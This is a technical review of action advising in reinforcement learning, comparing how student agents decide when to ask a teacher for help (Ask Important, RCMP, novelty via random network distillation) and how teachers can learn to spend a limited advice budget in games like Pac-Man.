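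Students with deep neural networks provide some evidence on the other side. *Inter-agent Transfer Learning in Communication-constrained Settings* (Boksi and Ravindran, 2024) tests a version of Ask Important without a fixed threshold. The student asks for advice when the range of its Q-values is at least the average range since its network last changed. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, the student reached the target score after about 400 episodes, compared with 860 when it used the same budget at the start and 1,400 without advice. The method also beat early advice in Lunar Lander (1,300 episodes against 1,900) and Mountain Car (11,200 against 14,300).

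These results are averages over only five runs, and the budgets were 35,000 to 300,000 suggestions, more than any person would give. The threshold returns to zero after each change to the network, so the student always asks in the next state, even when the choice of action matters little. This spreads the questions out over time, and some of the gain may come from that spacing. Boksi and Ravindran didn't test a student that spreads its questions out at random.

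### Why the joint rule saves so little

When the student used Ask Important to decide when to ask for advice and the teacher used mistake correcting to decide when to give it, students scored 18.5 points more on average than with mistake correcting alone. The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter. The teacher assessed 7,671 (11%) fewer states but had to remain available for 140 episodes instead of 90. (One sentence in the paper gives 50 episodes for mistake correcting, which appears to be the difference between 140 and 90.) The joint rule would be slightly better for the person in the car but worse for the visiting expert.

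A simple model explains most of this. Let $m$ be the fraction of all states in which the teacher would give advice if it saw them all, and let $q$ be the fraction in which the student calls. Let $r$ be the fraction of the states needing advice that the student's calls cover. To give $n$ suggestions, a teacher that always watches has to assess $n/m$ states. If it waits for calls, practice has to go on for $n/(mr)$ states, and the teacher assesses a fraction $q$ of them:

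$$\text{states assessed} = \frac{q}{r} \cdot \frac{n}{m}$$

The student's calls save the teacher's attention only if $r > q$, meaning that the student picks out the states that need advice better than chance would. Under a joint rule, teaching also takes $1/r$ times as long, which is longer unless the student calls in every state that needs advice.

Students using Ask Important called the teacher in about half of all states, so $q$ is 0.5. The increase from 90 to 140 episodes suggests $r$ is about 0.64, which would give a saving of 22%. The actual saving was half that, probably in part because the teacher keeps watching after each suggestion, which the model leaves out.

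### Why some calls were worse than random ones

Random calls have $r = q$ and should save nothing. Amir and colleagues tested a student that called the teacher in a random half of all states, and the teacher again corrected important mistakes. This student learned less than the one using Ask Important and needed significantly more of the teacher's attention, over a longer period. So after only 100 games, the student's Q-values already contain useful information about where it needs help.

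When the teacher used mistake correcting, students using Ask Uncertain or Ask Unfamiliar learned more than students with no advice, but they learned less and needed more attention than students who called at random. In the model, $r$ was lower than $q$, meaning that the students called in the wrong places and the teacher mostly looked without giving advice.

With Ask Uncertain, the student's test and the teacher's test conflict. The student asks for advice when its Q-values are within 30 points of each other, but the teacher gives advice only when its own Q-values are more than 200 apart. The student can therefore get advice only in states where it greatly underestimates how much the choice of action matters. Ask Unfamiliar has a milder version of the problem, because a new state isn't necessarily an important one. Amir and colleagues think that recognising unfamiliar states probably requires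 a measure of similarity designed for the task.

The conflict disappears if the teacher has no importance test of its own. That may be why Ask Uncertain and Ask Unfamiliar did about as well as Ask Important in the purely student-initiated experiments.

In a very easy task, the timing of questions may hardly matter. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) had a simulated robot arm ask for help whenever its progress stalled or reversed. The arm learned to pick up a cube every time with half as many questions as an arm that asked constantly, but so did an arm that asked at random. The student only had to learn to reach the cube's position on a table, and Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think many ways of timing questions work about equally well in such a simple task.

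### Students with more practice, or the wrong practice

The joint rule with Ask Important saved much more of the teacher's attention when the student had practised alone for 300 games instead of 100, because better Q-values make the student's judgement of which states are important more accurate. After 300 games, the teacher had to monitor about 92,200 fewer states than with mistake correcting, and the budget lasted only 10 episodes longer, compared with 50 after 100 games.

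That saving is larger than the 72,382 states that mistake correcting required with the less experienced student. Constant watching must therefore take more of the teacher's attention as the student improves, presumably because the teacher has to watch more good play to find each mistake. But advice also helps a more experienced student less, since that student has less left to learn, so the joint rule saves the most attention when teaching is least useful.

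Amir and colleagues also trained students for 150 games in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, then moved them to the full game. Eating a ghost there is worth 200 points, compared with 10 for an ordinary pellet, so a student that never learns to use power pellets misses a lot of points. Students with a teacher improved quickly. Those without advice did not improve, because their own exploration didn't correct the low weights they had already learned for the features that describe power pellets.

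Advice did more than speed up learning in this experiment, because the students without it were stuck for as long as the test ran. Torrey and Taylor had not expected advice to change the level a student finally reaches. An agent that has practised in a simplified simulator could get stuck in a similar way when it moves to the real task.

Ask Important was still the best rule for calling the teacher, which is surprising because the student hadn't learned what power pellets are worth. It may have worked because the student had already learned that ghosts are dangerous, so it called during chases, when a power pellet is most useful, but Amir and colleagues didn't test this. Ask Unfamiliar did better than before relative to the other rules, because states near a power pellet were both new and important. Students using Ask Uncertain scored higher after 400 episodes, but those using Ask Unfamiliar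 needed significantly less of the teacher's attention.

### When the teacher can't see the intended action

Mistake correcting requires the student to announce its next action, even if the teacher looks only when the student asks for help. Amir and colleagues repeated their tests with that information hidden, so the teacher had to give advice in every important state it assessed. Students learned significantly less, and the loss was similar whether the teacher watched all the time or waited to be asked.

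Hiding the action also reduced the attention required, but only because the teacher used up its budget sooner. Total attention is a flawed measure under a fixed budget because a teacher that wastes its suggestions finishes early and appears efficient. Comparing the attention needed to bring a student to a given score would avoid this problem.

Language models acting as tutors also give unnecessary help when they can't see how a student's attempt will turn out. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed several models a weaker model's written reasoning, 50 characters at a time, and let them step in once per problem. The tutors stepped in on 90% of problems. When they could first read the full reasoning and learn whether the answer was right, they stepped in on 54% and almost never interrupted a student that would have succeeded alone. This is only loosely comparable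 to the Pac-Man result, because knowing the outcome is a much bigger advantage than knowing the next action.

### Calling people away from other work

Amir and colleagues counted states that a program assessed, while *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) measured how calls for attention affect people who have something else to do. The robot in the 2019 study learns to sort four cups by color, and the teacher marks its actions as good or bad instead of suggesting actions. The robot calls the teacher only when no action in the current state has more good marks than bad ones, and it must leave a minimum gap between calls.

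In simulation, the teacher attended to an average of 18.7 actions over 100 episodes, compared with 184.7 when the robot called at regular intervals, and the robot also learned faster. This reduction is far larger than in Pac-Man, but the robot's task has few states, so the calls stop once the teacher has approved an action in each state the robot visits. A Pac-Man player rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it would keep calling under the same rule.

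Kessler Faulkner and colleagues then asked twelve people to copy out lists of words while teaching a real robot at another table. The participants copied an average of 77 words when they decided for themselves when to watch, 120 when the robot called at regular intervals and 136 when it called by the rule above. So about three-quarters of the increase came from having the robot call at all, and the rest from better timing. The robot took only twelve actions in each round, too few to show an effect on learning.

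A fixed timetable for giving advice is easy to set up and needs no estimate of importance or uncertainty. But it would do badly in a task like Pac-Man, where the student can make a fatal mistake at any moment and advice given a few steps later can't prevent it.

Amir and colleagues expect driving to have similar dangerous moments. They think that where agents can undo their mistakes, uncertainty and unfamiliarity would probably be better reasons than importance for a student to call its teacher. They also suggest that a student could learn from the calls its teacher ignores by modeling which states the teacher considers important.

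In most later work on students with deep neural networks, the student alone decides when to ask for advice. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes student-initiated advising as the primary choice in this setting. This approach depends entirely on the student's judgment of when it needs help, which was the less reliable part of the joint rule in Pac-Man.

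## How can a deep learning student tell that it needs advice?

A student that decides when to ask for advice needs a way to measure its own ignorance. Most students with deep neural networks either keep several estimates of each Q-value and ask when they disagree, or measure novelty, which is how much the current state differs from earlier ones. Both methods have sped up learning in games, sometimes without using the whole budget, but the best threshold for asking varies a lot between tasks. A student can also be confident but wrong, or uncertain about something that doesn't affect its choice.

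### Why visit counts fail

A student that stores its Q-values in a table can count how often it has visited each state. Torrey and Taylor's 2012 rule relied on such counts, and in 2017 Da Silva, Glatt and Costa used them to let agents decide when to ask for advice and when to give it.

Visit counts are little use when the state is an image of the screen, because the student rarely sees exactly the same image twice and nearly every count stays at zero. İlhan and colleagues replaced them for this reason. Counts also don't reflect how a neural network learns, since each update changes the estimates for many other states. This can improve estimates for states the student has never visited and spoil others it had already learned. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) object that a visit count may not match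 the uncertainty of the student's model and can therefore lead to unnecessary advice.

### Lack of experience versus chance

An outcome can be hard to predict because the student lacks experience (epistemic uncertainty) or because of randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the student learns.

In the grid world that Da Silva and colleagues use, an agent next to a hole has a 25% chance of falling in, whatever it does. A beginner doesn't know about this risk, but even an experienced agent that knows the probability can't predict whether it will fall this time. A student that asked for advice whenever the outcome was unpredictable would keep asking next to holes until it had used up its budget, long after it had learned the risk. The aim is therefore to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, separately from the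 randomness of the environment.

### Measuring disagreement with several heads

Da Silva and colleagues call their method Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP). A standard deep Q-network takes a state and outputs one Q-value for each action. RCMP gives the network several output layers, called heads, each with its own set of Q-values. The heads share the rest of the network but start with different random weights, and each can train on a different random sample of the student's experience. In unfamiliar states, the heads' estimates still depend heavily on those initial weights, but they converge as the student gains experience.

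The student's uncertainty in a state is the variance of each action's Q-value across the $h$ heads, averaged over the actions:

$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \mathrm{Var}\big(Q_1(s,a), \dots, Q_h(s,a)\big)$$

If $\mu(s)$ is above a threshold and some budget remains, the student asks for advice and follows it. Otherwise it acts and explores as usual, using the average of the heads as its Q-values.

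For example, a student might have three heads, two actions (A and B) and a threshold of 0.1. If the heads value an action at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, those values differ from their average by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3, or about 0.107.

| State | Values of A | Values of B | Gap between averages | $\mu(s)$ | RCMP asks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions unfamiliar | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 | 0.107 | Yes |
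| Only B unfamiliar | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 | 0.053 | No |
| Both actions well known | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A better according to every head | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.107 | Yes |

A student using Ask Uncertain, the rule based on the gap between Q-values, would ask for advice in all three states where the gap is zero. One of these is the state where both actions are well known and equally good, like the two directions in an empty corridor. The gap there stays at zero however much the student learns, so the student would never stop asking. With RCMP, the student stops asking once the heads agree. RCMP can therefore avoid one of the main ways Ask Uncertain wasted the teacher's attention, although Da Silva and colleagues didn't test the two rules against each other.

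The example also shows two weaknesses of RCMP. When only B is unfamiliar, one head prefers A, another prefers B and the third has no preference, so the student doesn't know what to do and advice might well help. But RCMP averages over the actions, which halves the score and takes it below the threshold. With four actions and only one unfamiliar, the score would be 0.027. In the last row, the heads disagree about how good the state is but all prefer A, so the student uses up a suggestion on a choice it has already made.

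### RCMP in Gridworld and Pong

Da Silva and colleagues first tested RCMP in their grid world, where reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into a hole loses 1. The student had five heads, a threshold of 0.11 and a budget of 700 suggestions from a teacher that played perfectly. Over 200 runs of 1,000 episodes each, RCMP did better than random timing and no advice. It did as well as importance advising but used less advice, because the student stopped asking when its uncertainty fell. Importance advising and random timing both used the whole budget. RCMP also doesn't need a teacher that has Q-values or watches every step.

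When the student's uncertainty was high, the teacher advised it until the end of the episode, which makes the comparison with random timing harder to interpret. Much of RCMP's advantage might come from long runs of consecutive advice rather than from using uncertainty to decide when to start advising. A random rule that also triggered advice for the rest of an episode would have separated the two effects.

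The second test used the Atari game Pong, in which the student sees only the screen. This student used an actor-critic algorithm, where one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the value of the state. The heads belonged to the critic, so the student asked for advice when it was unsure how well the game was going rather than unsure which action was better. The teacher was a trained agent that could win 21–0.

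RCMP scored higher than every other rule in Pong and again used less advice, but the evidence is fairly weak. There were only 20 runs, with a single evaluation game at each point on the learning curve, and the shaded bands show 60% confidence, which makes them less than half as wide as the usual 95% bands. If two 60% bands of equal width just fail to overlap, a gap at least that large would occur about 23% of the time even if the rules performed equally well. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that RCMP performs better than importance advising "across domains", but only the Pong result supports that, since the two rules tied in the grid world.

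### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty without using the student's Q-values. It needs two extra neural networks with the same structure and different random weights. One of them, the target $G$, never changes. The other, the predictor $\hat{G}$, learns to reproduce the target's output for the states that the student trains on. The output itself means nothing, but the predictor can match it well only for states like those it has practised on. The remaining error is therefore a measure of novelty:

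$$n(s) = \lVert \hat{G}(s) - G(s) \rVert^2$$

This works much like a visit count, except that it can handle images and gives a low score to new states that resemble familiar ones. Randomness in the environment doesn't inflate the score, because the target always gives the same output for the same state. A method that measured novelty by the error in predicting the next state would keep giving high scores to states next to the holes in the grid world, where even a well-trained model can't predict whether the agent will fall.

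İlhan and colleagues brought RND to action advising in 2019. Their agents used RND's prediction error to decide when to ask for advice and whether they knew enough to give it.

### When the teacher arrives late

Both disagreement and novelty fall as the student practises, whether or not it gets advice. If the teacher arrives late, the student may already have settled on a bad policy. The states it visits are then familiar and its estimates no longer change much, so it doesn't ask for advice.

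*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* proposes a small change to RND to solve this. The predictor learns only from states in which the student has received advice, so the novelty $n(s)$ now measures how much state $s$ differs from those states. The student asks for advice with probability $n(s)/\eta$, capped at 1, where $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta$ = 0.001, for example, a novelty of 0.0004 gives a 40% chance of asking.

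The predictor also updates immediately after each suggestion. A deep Q-network instead stores its experience and trains on random samples of it later, so its uncertainty about a state can stay high for some time after the student receives advice there. The study gives this delay as another reason for the new method but doesn't test how much harm it does.

In the main test of the idea, the student had to cross a 9 × 9 grid within 50 steps, and the teacher arrived only after 25,000 of the 100,000 training steps. With budgets of both 5,000 and 50,000 suggestions, students that relied on uncertainty or ordinary state novelty failed to learn from the teacher, while those using advice novelty succeeded. The results are averages over nine runs. A student that had already learned the task well on its own would ask for advice just as often, a drawback of the method that this test couldn't reveal.

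The study then compared the rules in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with the teacher present from the start. Students trained for 1.5 million steps with a budget of 50,000 suggestions. The table gives their final scores, averaged over eight runs according to the paper's text but five according to the caption of its results table. The last column gives the average percentage difference from early advising across the five games.

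| Rule | Asterix | Breakout | Freeway | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Compared with early advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice novelty | 24.3 | 97.2 | 9.5 | 43.2 | 126.1 | +20.3% |
| State novelty | 24.3 | 92.1 | 9.8 | 39.3 | 127.7 | +17.0% |
| Uncertainty | 21.7 | 86.7 | 9.5 | 34.7 | 129.2 | +9.7% |
| Random timing | 16.0 | 86.8 | 9.2 | 37.3 | 126.7 | +5.6% |
| Early advising | 23.7 | 59.8 | 9.2 | 32.3 | 127.5 | – |
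| No advice | 11.3 | 54.1 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 124.5 | −35.0% |
| Teacher | 29.3 | 81.2 | 5.8 | 146.6 | 146.1 | – |

Advice novelty had the best average, but its final scores did not differ significantly from ordinary state novelty's in any game. The main evidence for it is therefore the late-teacher test. Advice novelty was significantly better than early advising only in Breakout and Seaquest, and excluding Breakout reduces its average advantage from 20% to about 10%.

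The table also doesn't show that novelty is a better signal than RCMP's, because the "uncertainty" student used a network with adjustable random noise in its weights instead of separate heads. It measured its uncertainty as the variance this noise caused in the highest Q-value.

The best way to spread out advice depends on the game. In Asterix, early advising did almost as well as the novelty rules, while random timing did badly, perhaps because the student has to follow the teacher for many steps in a row. In Breakout, random timing did far better than early advising. The study suggests this is because the teacher has little to do while the ball is in the air, so the student learns more from its own varied moves than from repeated advice to stay still.

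### Ensembles, dropout and variance networks

RCMP's heads are only one way to estimate uncertainty. Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, compared three others inside the same asking rule:

- An ensemble consists of several complete networks, in this case two to five, each trained on its own random samples. As in RCMP, the student measures how much they disagree.
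- Dropout uses one extra network and switches off some of its units at random. The student runs the same state through it ten times and measures how much the answers vary.
- A variance network outputs two numbers for each action, a Q-value and an estimate of how widely the training targets scatter around it.

The ensemble and dropout estimate epistemic uncertainty, while the variance network estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Nuttall tested all three methods on four standard control tasks, with a budget of 2,000 suggestions and 15 runs per method. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft. The table shows the area under the learning curve, and a larger area is better.

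| Task | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,254 | 1,212 | 1,463 | 1,166 |
| Acrobot | −12,857 | −13,959 | −11,154 | −15,176 |
| Mountain Car | −10,818 | −11,506 | −10,906 | −11,712 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,992 | 1,858 | 1,967 | 1,135 |

The variance network performed significantly better than the other methods in Cartpole and Acrobot, and about as well as the ensemble in the other two tasks. Dropout performed worst of the three in every task. The ranking in Lunar Lander means little because the standard errors there were as high as 950.

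The variance network did surprisingly well, given that advice can't remove aleatoric uncertainty. The physics of Cartpole and Acrobot involves no randomness, so the scatter must have another source. A likely one is the student's targets, which keep shifting while it is still learning. If so, the variance network was partly measuring how unsettled the student's knowledge was. Nuttall didn't test this explanation.

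The three methods also asked for advice at different times. In Cartpole, the dropout student used all 2,000 suggestions within about 25 episodes, and its uncertainty kept rising even after it had mastered the task. The ensemble student asked for almost no advice in the first 30 episodes and had used 1,653 suggestions by episode 100. The variance network student had used only 409 by then and had learned faster than the other two. Nuttall compared these students with one that got no advice, but not with students that got advice early or at random, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from good timing.

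### Choosing a threshold

The variance of Q-values depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the variance 100 times larger, so a threshold chosen for one task does not carry over to another. Nuttall used 0.3 in Cartpole, 0.05 in Acrobot and 16 in Lunar Lander. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* tuned its thresholds separately for each MinAtar game, and the best value of $\eta$ ranged from 0.001 in Asterix to 0.05 in Freeway and Seaquest.

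As with importance advising, tuning the threshold can take far more training than the advice saves. Nuttall tried 24 combinations of settings for each method on each task.

One solution is to compare the student's current uncertainty with recent values instead of a fixed number. Under Nuttall's adaptive rule, the student asks for advice when the current state is more uncertain than a certain share of recent states. That share starts at 75%, rises when the student's latest score is above its recent average, and falls otherwise, so an improving student asks less. The adaptive rule gave a larger area under the curve than the tuned fixed thresholds in seven of the twelve combinations of task and method, which is a good result given that it needs no tuning for each task. However, some states are always more uncertain than most others, so the student never stops asking completely, even when it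 has nothing left to learn.

The best threshold also depends on the quality of the adviser. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) let an already trained agent consult a language model in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. The agent estimated its uncertainty with dropout and didn't learn from the advice. For language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the best thresholds were above 0.9, which prevented most of their bad suggestions. For the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, the best threshold on one map size was only 0.12, so the agent consulted it at nearly every step.

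### One suggestion or several in a row

A student may learn little from a single suggestion if the right action helps only as part of a longer manoeuvre. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), using a simulated car that learned to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car asked for advice when its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty was high compared with recent values, and could do so for up to half of its training.

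| Advice | Success in dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step per request | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps per request | 73.5% | 60.7% |

After five steps of advice, the car had to drive without help for at least five more. Longer stretches of 10 or 20 steps did no better. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only three training runs per method, with standard deviations of about 3 to 7 percentage points. But the results fit those from the grid world, where RCMP did well with advice until the end of the episode and scattered random advice did badly.

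Abouelazm and colleagues deliberately included aleatoric uncertainty, arguing that a car should be cautious at a junction where it can't see oncoming traffic, however often it has been there. That makes sense if advice is meant to prevent crashes during training as well as to teach. But they didn't test the two kinds of uncertainty separately, or compare their method with five-step advice at random times, so the gain may come mostly from the longer stretches of advice.

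### Confident mistakes

The heads of a network can all agree and still be wrong. They learn from the same rewards and share most of their weights, so if the student never explores a better route, no head will learn its value. The late-teacher test shows how much this can harm the student's performance.

Nuttall also checked whether the uncertainty estimates were the right size. If they were, a 90% interval around a Q-value would contain the true value 90% of the time. Nuttall estimated the true value by playing 100 times from the start of the task, and found that all three methods mostly underestimated uncertainty. This may not matter much for advising, where the student mainly needs to rank states correctly. In Lunar Lander, the ensemble's intervals were far more accurate than the variance network's, but the two learned about equally well with fixed thresholds. However, the check covered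 only the starting state, which every student sees in every episode, and overconfidence would be more dangerous in rare states.

A change in the environment can cause the same problem. *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. If someone moves a door, the view may still look familiar, and the agent heads confidently towards the wrong place. The system's signal can stay low in this case because it measures how undecided the agent is between actions, not whether the agent has recognised its situation correctly.

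Their experiments also show that asking for advice at the right time can still fail to help. In a maze of four rooms, a language model that received only the agent's current view almost never changed the agent's action, and the success rate was about 54%, compared with 53% without help. When the model also received a map of the places the agent had seen and a record of its moves, the success rate rose to 70%.

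In *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a separate proxy model to extract features from each state, and the student asks for advice according to how similar those features are to earlier ones. They report faster learning than with earlier methods. Mistakes in the student's Q-values don't carry over to the separate model, but the student could presumably still fail to ask for advice when a moved door looks familiar.

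### New states where the choice doesn't matter

Uncertainty is useful for advising only if resolving it could change what the student does. Shihab and colleagues point out that a new state may need no advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action. The last row of the RCMP example is one such case. A familiar state can need advice if a small change in the estimates would reverse the student's choice. Counting how many heads prefer each action would distinguish these cases better than RCMP's variance, although it wouldn't show how much reward a wrong choice would lose.

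In one paper's tests with a small language model as the adviser, a rule based on epistemic uncertainty alone did not help. On a task where the student had to walk to an object, a student using the rule asked 557 questions over 60 episodes and averaged a return of 0.087, compared with 0.093 for a student that never asked, a difference within the margin of error. The student's uncertainty was above the threshold in nearly every state it visited, so the rule did almost nothing to select the states where advice would help. The paper's own method reached 0.122 with only 75 questions. Since that method did not significantly beat early advising, most of its advantage over the uncertainty rule may come from following bad advice less often.

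The broadest comparison so far also found no consistently best method. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when a trained agent should hand control to an expert in unfamiliar versions of 19 tasks, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot manipulation. All of the methods fell well short of a near-optimal rule that the researchers trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the simple form of the rules these methods can produce. The agent didn't learn during these tests, so the results apply only indirectly to students.

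## Can a teacher learn how to spend its budget?

Most of the rules described so far depend on a threshold that someone has to tune, often separately for each kind of student. A teacher can instead learn by trial and error when to give advice, much as the student learns the task. In Pac-Man, teachers trained this way matched or slightly beat the tuned rules with a weak student, but not with a strong one. Training them took thousands of games, far more than the advice could save any single student.

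### The teacher's decision problem

In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas treat teaching as its own reinforcement learning task. At every step, the teacher either suggests an action or stays silent. Its state includes what it can observe about the student, the number of suggestions left and its own Q-values for the game. Its reward should reflect how well the student is learning. The teacher improves its advising rule over repeated sessions, each covering many of the student's episodes.

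The remaining budget has to be part of the state because every suggestion leaves one fewer for later. Let $g(s)$ be the gain from advising in state $s$, and let $V(s,b)$ be the total gain the teacher can still expect from state $s$ with $b$ suggestions left. If advice doesn't much affect which state $s'$ comes next, the teacher should advise when

$$g(s) \ge \gamma\,\big[V(s',b) - V(s',b-1)\big]$$

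The right-hand side is the value of saving one more suggestion for later. Suppose the teacher has one suggestion left and could gain 80 points by using it now, but there is a 50% chance of reaching a state where it would gain 300. Waiting is worth about 150 points, so the teacher should stay silent. With hundreds of suggestions left and little training to go, it should advise for almost any gain. A fixed threshold can't adjust to how many suggestions and how much training remain.

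Learning such a rule is hard, partly because the student keeps changing. The same suggestion in the same state can have different effects in game 5 and game 500. Adding the episode number to the teacher's state helps, but it is a crude measure of progress because some students learn faster than others. The effects of advice also appear late. A suggestion in game 3 might improve the score in game 40, and by then the teacher may have given hundreds of others.

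The biggest difficulty is getting enough data. A Pac-Man agent that plays 1,000 games gets 1,000 episodes of practice, but a teacher that watches a student play 1,000 games gets only one episode and needs a new beginner for the next. That is easy to arrange when the student is a program, but a person can't go back to being a beginner.

*Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) offers solutions to the first two problems. In principle, the teacher's state should be all of the student's learned parameters, because these determine how the student will respond. That is too much information to learn from, so the teacher instead observes a sample of the student's inputs and outputs. The teacher receives a reward of −1 at every step until the student reaches a target performance, plus the change in the student's performance since the previous step. Over a session, these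 changes add up to the final performance minus the initial one, so they give the teacher earlier feedback without changing which teaching policy is best.

Their teachers learned to choose practice tasks for reinforcement learning students and to set the learning rate for image classifiers. They outperformed several hand-made methods, but they didn't suggest actions and had no advice budget. Frequently measuring a student's progress is also slow in a game like Pac-Man, where each reliable measurement takes dozens of games.

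### Learning from the student's rewards

In *Teacher-Student Framework* (2014), Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng were the first to train a teacher to decide when to spend a fixed budget. The teacher's state consists of the student's state, the action the student has announced, the remaining budget and the episode number. Its reward is a modified version of the student's own reward, with a bonus when the student reaches the goal in few steps. In Mountain Car, the only task they tested, the learned rule outperformed Torrey and Taylor's hand-made ones. They also improved how the student uses advice, which led to better results with the hand-made rules too.

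This reward has the advantage of depending on what the student achieves. But the teacher has to observe the student's rewards, and someone has to redesign the bonus for each new task. Da Silva and colleagues also doubted in 2017 that the benefits make up for poor performance early in learning. A teacher that hasn't yet learned when to advise gives its first students badly timed advice.

### Advising as constrained exploitation

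Fachantidis and colleagues start from the fact that the student always follows advice, so a teacher that gives advice is in effect choosing the student's action. In reinforcement learning, exploitation means taking the best action known so far, and exploration means trying something else. Advising is therefore exploitation, while staying silent is a kind of exploration because the student makes its own choice. The budget limits how often the teacher can exploit, so they call the problem constrained exploitation. The same description fits a partly autonomous robot that an operator can steer remotely only a limited number of times.

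They measure the cost of the student's mistakes by what they call value regret:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Big[\max_a Q^*(s_t,a) - Q^*(s_t,\pi_t(s_t))\Big]$$

Here $\pi_t(s_t)$ is the action the student chooses at step $t$, and $T$ is the point where it stops improving. $Q^*$ contains the values for the policy the student will eventually reach, not the teacher's policy. The ideal teacher for a student would therefore be the same student after training. For example, a student with coarse features may represent two different states as the same, so it can't keep using advice that depends on telling them apart.

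Nobody knows $Q^*$ in advance, so their algorithm, Q-Teaching, uses the teacher's own Q-values instead. This gives up the adjustment for what the student can eventually learn. When the teacher suggests its best action $a^*$, its reward is

$$r_T = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,\hat{a})$$

and when it stays silent, its reward is zero. The algorithm has two versions, which differ in the comparison action $\hat{a}$:

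- In the announced-action version, $\hat{a}$ is the action the student was about to take.
- In the worst-action version, $\hat{a}$ is the action with the lowest Q-value, so the reward equals the range used in importance advising. This version can work without announcements from the student.

The teacher learns from these rewards with ordinary Q-learning. Its state includes the game features, the remaining budget, the episode number and whether the current state resulted from advice. The worst-action version is in effect importance advising with a threshold that can change with the budget and the stage of training.

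Q-Teaching gives the teacher no reward for staying silent, so the teacher can't get any more reward once its budget is gone. The session can end there, whereas Zimmer's method requires the teacher to watch the student's whole training run. However, neither version of the Q-Teaching reward measures whether the student learns anything. The worst-action version gives as much reward for advice in a state the student has already mastered as in one where it always chooses the wrong action. The announced-action version rewards the teacher only for correcting mistakes, not for preventing later ones.

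### Learned rules against tuned rules

Fachantidis and colleagues trained each kind of teacher for 500 sessions and tested it on 30 students. All the teachers suggested actions from the same strong Pac-Man policy, so they differed only in when they gave advice. The table gives average scores over the student's 1,000 training episodes. The last column is the average session length multiplied by 500.

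| Rule | Sees intended action? | Weak student | Strong student | Training games (weak / strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer's method | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 | 500,000 / 500,000 |
| Q-Teaching, worst action | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 | 21,000 / 14,000 |
| Q-Teaching, announced action | Yes | 2,062 | 3,222 | 12,500 / 11,000 |
| Mistake correcting, tuned | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 | – |
| Q-Teaching, worst action | No | 2,048 | 3,116 | 9,000 / 11,500 |
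| Importance advising, tuned | No | 2,027 | 3,162 | – |

With the weak student, Zimmer's method did best, but it beat tuned mistake correcting by only 59 points. With the strong student, mistake correcting was significantly better than every learned rule. When the teacher couldn't see the intended action, Q-Teaching and importance advising did not differ significantly for either student, and with the strong student neither was significantly better than no advice. The journal version of the paper concludes that Q-Teaching performs at least as well as the other methods, but with the strong student its gain over no advice was less than half that of mistake correcting.

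One likely reason is that the learned rules used up the budget too soon. With the strong student, the Q-Teaching teachers ran out of suggestions after 11 to 13 games on average, and the teacher using Zimmer's method ran out after 8, whereas the budget lasted 240 games with mistake correcting. Q-Teaching's exploration may have contributed. At the start of training, the teacher chooses at random half the time, so it advises in at least a quarter of all states. If it can't see the student's intended action, 1,000 suggestions then last at most 4,000 steps, or about five games of average length. The session ends when the suggestions run out, so the teacher learns little about how much a suggestion would help in game 100. The random choices become rarer as training goes on, and Fachantidis and colleagues didn't test whether they caused the problem.

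They were also surprised that the announced-action version didn't do better, since its reward is more precise. They attribute this to the reward changing as the student improves, so the teacher needs longer training and more information about the student's progress than the episode number provides.

### Does the training pay for itself?

Each learned rule in the table took at least 9,000 games to train, while a student needs only 400 to 800 to learn alone. Training such a rule could be worthwhile only for a teacher with many students.

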